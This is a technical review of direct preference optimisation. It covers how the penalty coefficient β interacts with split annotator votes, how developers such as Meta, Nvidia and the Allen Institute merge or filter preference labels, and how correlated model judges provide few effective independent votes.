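Two nearly opposite rules for setting β both improved on a fixed β, so the gains do not show which pairs need a stronger penalty. Filtering may explain part of the gain in *β-DPO*. Both methods also change β during training, which could help regardless of the rule used.

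### Choosing β when labels are split

None of these experiments varies both β and annotator agreement. The flip test by Wu and colleagues comes closest, but it reversed single labels at random, which simulates labelling mistakes rather than differences in annotators' preferences. In a direct test, researchers would sort response pairs that each have many votes into unanimous, lopsided and evenly divided groups, train on each group at several values of β, and count how often each policy produces the kind of response the minority preferred.

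Until someone runs such a test, advice on split labels has to rely on the odds formula and evidence from other kinds of data. If the split comes from careless labelling, changing β is unlikely to fix it. Lowering β did not restore performance when 40% of the labels were flipped, and raising the KL penalty did not help in the earlier experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler. There is better evidence for using a loss designed for noisy labels.

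If annotators want different things, a developer has to decide, before choosing β, how often the model should write the response the minority prefers. An ordinary sweep cannot settle this, because it selects the β whose responses a judge likes best, and that judge may share the majority's taste. The formula suggests that the usual values of β, from 0.01 to 0.1, leave the minority's response with little probability. A higher β preserves more of that response's probability, but also limits how much the policy learns from pairs on which everyone agrees. Soft Preference Learning avoids this trade-off in principle by using a separate coefficient to control variety.

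The best β also depends on the merging rule, as the experiments with geometric-averaged DPO showed. A developer who switches from majority votes to soft labels should therefore repeat the sweep over β. Otherwise, a difference in results between the two rules may arise only because the old β suited one better.

#### Learning rate, training length and the reference policy

Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in every run, so their sweep cannot show whether the best β depends on the learning rate. It plausibly would, because their optimiser, RMSProp, rescales gradients to a similar size, which largely cancels the factor of β in front of the DPO gradient. The weight σ(−m) remains, and it falls to 0.05 when the margin m reaches 3. To reach that margin, the log-ratio between the two responses must change by 60 at β = 0.05 and by 600 at β = 0.005. With a low β, the learning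 rate and the number of steps may therefore affect where the policy stops more than the penalty does.

This would explain why long training and a low β did so much damage together in Huang and colleagues' experiment. It also makes saved checkpoints useful, because a policy trained with a low β may perform best after a quarter of the data. A developer who evaluated only the final version would then wrongly blame β alone for the poor result.

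The right β also depends on the reference policy, so a published value may not suit a different one. If the reference policy was trained on poor text, the experiments with film reviews and dialogue support a lower β, though retraining the reference policy on better text may be safer than letting the trained policy move further from it on doubtful labels. If the responses in the dataset came from other models, the reference policy may assign them very low probability, and a β tuned on a model's own responses may not suit them.

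## Developers' reports: how labels are collected and merged in practice

Developers who publish their methods usually reduce each pair's labels to a single winner before DPO starts, and some discard the pairs on which annotators disagree. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on people's comparisons (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). At Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues collected ratings of each response from several annotators for *HelpSteer2* (2024). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues added direct comparisons of the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), and Wang, Zeng and colleagues extended the comparisons to science, code and 13 languages in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The Allen Institute for AI used a model judge for *Tulu 3* (2024).

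| Source | Annotators per pair | Scale | How one response wins | What the developer discards | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Not given | Four strengths, from marginally to significantly better | The annotator's choice | Pairs with either of the two weaker strengths | 0.1 |
| *HelpSteer2* | Three, or five if the first three strongly disagree | Five points for each response | Higher average helpfulness, using the three closest annotators | Pairs with widely spread ratings or equal scores | 0.001 |
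| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Three to five | −3 to 3, without 0 | Rounded average of the three closest labels | Pairs with widely spread labels or an average that rounds to 0 | 0.01 or 0.001 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Three to five | −3 to 3, without 0 | Rounded average of the three closest labels | The same pairs as in the row above | No DPO run |
| *Tulu 3* | One model judge | 1 to 5 on four criteria | Highest average, paired with a random lower-rated response | The other two of four responses | 5, with a length-normalised loss |

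The DPO runs all started from a model that could already follow instructions, and that model normally also serves as the reference policy. The reports describe what each developer did and how the final model scored. They rarely compare runs that differ only in the rule for merging annotators' labels, so a high score is not evidence that the rule was good.

### Llama 3: keeping only strong preferences

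Meta's annotators compared two responses from different models, rated how much better the preferred one was, and could then edit it. Meta ran six rounds of this process and trained only on pairs where the annotator had rated one response "better" or "significantly better".

This filter probably removes many careless choices between similar responses. But one annotator's strong preference doesn't mean that others agree. In the HelpSteer2 labels that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 15% of pairs. After filtering, Meta didn't use the strength of the preference. It had trained earlier reward models with a larger margin for stronger preferences, but dropped this because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

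Meta also added a term to the DPO loss, with a coefficient of 0.2, that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely, which the ordinary loss does not do. For DPO, Meta mainly used the newest batches of labels, whose responses came from the best recent models and so resembled what the policy would write.

### Nvidia's filter leaves only unanimous labels

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a label of −3 means that response 1 is much better and 3 that response 2 is much better. Annotators cannot declare a tie, though they can reject both responses as invalid. Nvidia merges the valid labels in four steps:

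1. Keep the three labels that are closest to one another.
2. Drop the pair if these three labels differ by more than 2.
3. Average them and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the pair if the result is 0.

In the paper's example, four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which differ by up to 4, so the pair is dropped.

Together, these steps remove every pair on which the three remaining annotators disagree about the winner. Because the scale has no zero, labels that favour opposite responses can differ by 2 or less only if they are −1 and 1. A mix of three such labels averages 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0. The original annotators may still have disagreed about a surviving pair, because the first step can remove up to two dissenters.

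Suppose three annotators slightly prefer response 2 and a fourth strongly prefers response 1, giving labels of 1, 1, 1 and −3. The first step removes the −3, which makes the 3–1 vote unanimous, and DPO has no finite optimum for a unanimous vote. If a fifth annotator also gives −3, the merged label still favours response 2, although the plain average of the five labels, −0.6, favours response 1.

The limit on the spread removed 10% of the pairs, and rounding to zero removed 22% of the rest, leaving 7,118. Nvidia excluded these pairs to avoid adding noise from uncertain labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* explains that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The filter therefore discards differences in taste along with mistakes.

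This filtering also changes what the published agreement figures mean. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preference labels. It rose to 0.843 after the developers kept only the three closest labels for each pair of responses and dropped pairs where those three were too far apart, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose labels averaged zero. Selecting labels for their agreement is bound to raise kappa, so the higher figures describe the filtered dataset and not how much people agree about the responses.

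For the earlier ratings, Nvidia's contractor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. As with reliability weighting, the risk is that an annotator with unusual tastes can look careless. Altogether, about half of the ratings collected for *HelpSteer2* are not in the final dataset.

The contractor may also affect how strong the recorded preferences are. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one company supplied the annotators for English and code, and their merged labels clustered around −2 and 2. Another supplied the multilingual annotators, whose merged labels clustered around 0. The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Nvidia's filter keeps three labels that agree on the winner, whether they are weak or strong. Meta's rule for Llama 3, which drops weak preferences,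 would discard more pairs from cautious annotators even if they agreed with each other as often as other annotators did.

### What Nvidia's DPO runs achieved

For the DPO run in *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia preferred the response with the higher helpfulness score and ignored the ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It dropped pairs with equal scores, which left 7,221 training pairs, about 71% of those available. The run used β = 0.001, far below the usual range, but its seven epochs in batches of 128 pairs came to only about 395 updates. The researchers tested a checkpoint every 25 updates, and selecting a good one may have limited how far the policy moved more than the penalty set by β did.

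The Arena-Hard score rose from 39.6 to 41.8, which is within the margin of error, while the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 32.9% to 30.7%.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared three ways to handle preference strength when training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct: ignoring it, requiring a larger margin for stronger preferences, and multiplying the loss by the strength (1, 2 or 3). Arena-Hard scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all slightly below the starting model's 55.7. These results are weak evidence of which method is best, because the margins of error were almost 3 points and the version that ignored strength used a different β from the other two.

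REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, reached 85.0 with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, so Nvidia used a version of it instead of DPO in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The high scores associated with the HelpSteer datasets are therefore mostly evidence about reward models and reinforcement learning. Meta, by contrast, found that DPO needed less computation and performed better than proximal policy optimisation for Llama 3.

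### Why developers turned to model judges

Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that the first public preference datasets used crowdworkers or volunteers with little quality control. UltraFeedback and Nectar then used GPT-4 instead, which they say gave better labels than poorly supervised annotators. Labelling with a model also makes it easier to build large datasets. *Tulu 3* used about 271,000 pairs for its smaller model and 334,000 for its larger one, roughly forty times as many as Nvidia's first two datasets provided.

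Model judges also have drawbacks. According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the right response in 86% of cases on RewardBench, a test for reward models, and tends to favour its own writing. OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 has labelled. Judges can also be sensitive to the order of the responses. In Nvidia's comparisons, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, a gap of 5 points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite gaps of 25 to 75 points for GPT-4 and Claude.

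For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The average of these ratings combines one model's scores on four criteria, rather than the judgements of several people. If GPT-4o gives one response 5, 5, 3 and 3 and another 4, 4, 4 and 5, the second ranks higher, with an average of 4.25 against 4. The dataset contains no estimate of how many users would prefer the first.

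The choice of judge made little difference to benchmark scores. When each of five judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts and responses, average scores after DPO ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. Either the judges mostly picked the same winners or the benchmarks were insensitive to the differences.

*Tulu 3* also took the prompts from HelpSteer2, MultiPref and UltraFeedback, generated new responses and had the judge label them. Models trained on the new versions performed better. This does not show that the judge's labels were better than people's, because the responses changed too.

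#### Why β = 5 is not a strong penalty

Tulu 3's β of 5 is not directly comparable to Llama 3's 0.1, because Tulu 3's loss divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens. Its β is equivalent to an ordinary β of 5/50 = 0.1 for two responses of 50 tokens, and 0.01 for two responses of 500 tokens. If the dataset contained split votes, training would therefore exaggerate disagreement about long answers more than disagreement about short ones.

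In an early test with three epochs of training, the average score rose from 46.8 at β = 2 to 53.4 at β = 5 and 55.7 at β = 15, the last of which only equalled the score before DPO. Training for a single epoch at β = 5 gave 57.3, so shortening the training helped more than strengthening the penalty.

### Olmo 3: pairs that nobody compares

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, goes further for its reasoning models by labelling each response according to which model wrote it, so there are no votes to merge. In the dataset for the smaller model, each pair has a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

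The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that preference training depends on the gap in quality between two responses and can work even if neither is especially good. When the small model writes the better response, the pair gets a wrong label. A more systematic risk is that the policy learns superficial habits that distinguish the two models.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that pairs from one strong and one weak model underperformed. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B generated the pairs, the average change over seven benchmarks ranged from a 3.0% fall to a 1.6% rise. The paper suggests that using several models makes it harder for the policy to rely on superficial features.

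The scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model show what the DPO stage added to a much longer recipe.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

DPO improved chat and mathematics but worsened precise instruction-following, which reinforcement learning then raised above its level before DPO. Related work also set the penalty coefficient, β, in the range of Tulu 3's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tried β = 5 and 10, and *WildTrace* (2026), by an outside team, used 5 to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the Olmo team's preference pairs for non-reasoning responses.

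### Model reports from 2026

DPO was still part of at least four recipes that developers published in 2026. *Ministral 3* (2026), from Mistral AI, comes closest to using a vote share. During training, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss weights the two possible winners by these probabilities, so it is the soft-label loss with the reward model's estimates in place of people's votes. The developers calibrate the estimates and rescale the loss to make it less sensitive to β. They found this online version significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset, but the two methods differed in the source of the responses as well as the labels.

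*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training for one epoch with β = 0.1 on more than 100,000 preference pairs from several sources. A reward model scored the writing samples, while people built and labelled the instruction-following pairs. For safety, the developers first tried human-written refusals as the chosen responses. These refusals had a low probability under the starting model, and training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Using refusals generated by the model itself avoided both problems. The probability of a chosen response under the reference policy can therefore matter even when the label is clearly right.

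For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, a leading language model criticised the responses and supplied the preferred one. The dataset had more than 200,000 pairs, and DPO improved instruction-following in Arabic and English.

The Instella developers reused Olmo 3's preference pairs. At first, DPO made their model less accurate, although the same recipe had worked on a model with a different architecture. They fixed this by turning off two mechanisms that balance the load between parts of the network. A poor result after DPO can thus come from the training settings even when the labels are sound.

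### How many independent votes a panel of judges provides

A developer could try to recover a vote share by asking several model judges about each pair. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three inference datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label.

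If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of effective votes from k judges is

k / ( 1 + (k − 1) × φ )

On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators on the three datasets ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

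The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Weighting judges by reliability, including with the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

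The human majority is a debatable standard on items that divide people, and all nine judges may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority view. Newer models might also be less alike. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where nine judges choosing between two responses provided about 2.0 effective votes.

Treating nine such votes as independent can greatly exaggerate the evidence. With VPO's formula and c = 1, a 9–0 vote gives a target of 10/11, and at β = 0.1 the multiplier on the reference odds is 10 billion. If the nine votes carry only as much information as two independent votes, the target is 3/4 and the multiplier is 59,049.

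### Sending the difficult pairs to people

Some developers combine human and language-model annotators to save money. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels all the data. A reward model trained on those labels then helps to find the pairs that the language model probably got wrong, and people label those pairs. The process repeats, and aims to match fully human labelling with a fraction of the effort. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a similar method in which a separate verifier checks the model's labels and people redo the doubtful ones.

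Such methods are meant to find pairs that the model mislabels, which may not be the pairs on which people disagree. In the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reward models and a model judge were poor at detecting divisive pairs, so routing based on a model's confidence could leave many of these pairs with a single machine-made label. To find them, a developer would also have to show several people a random sample of the pairs on which the model appears confident.
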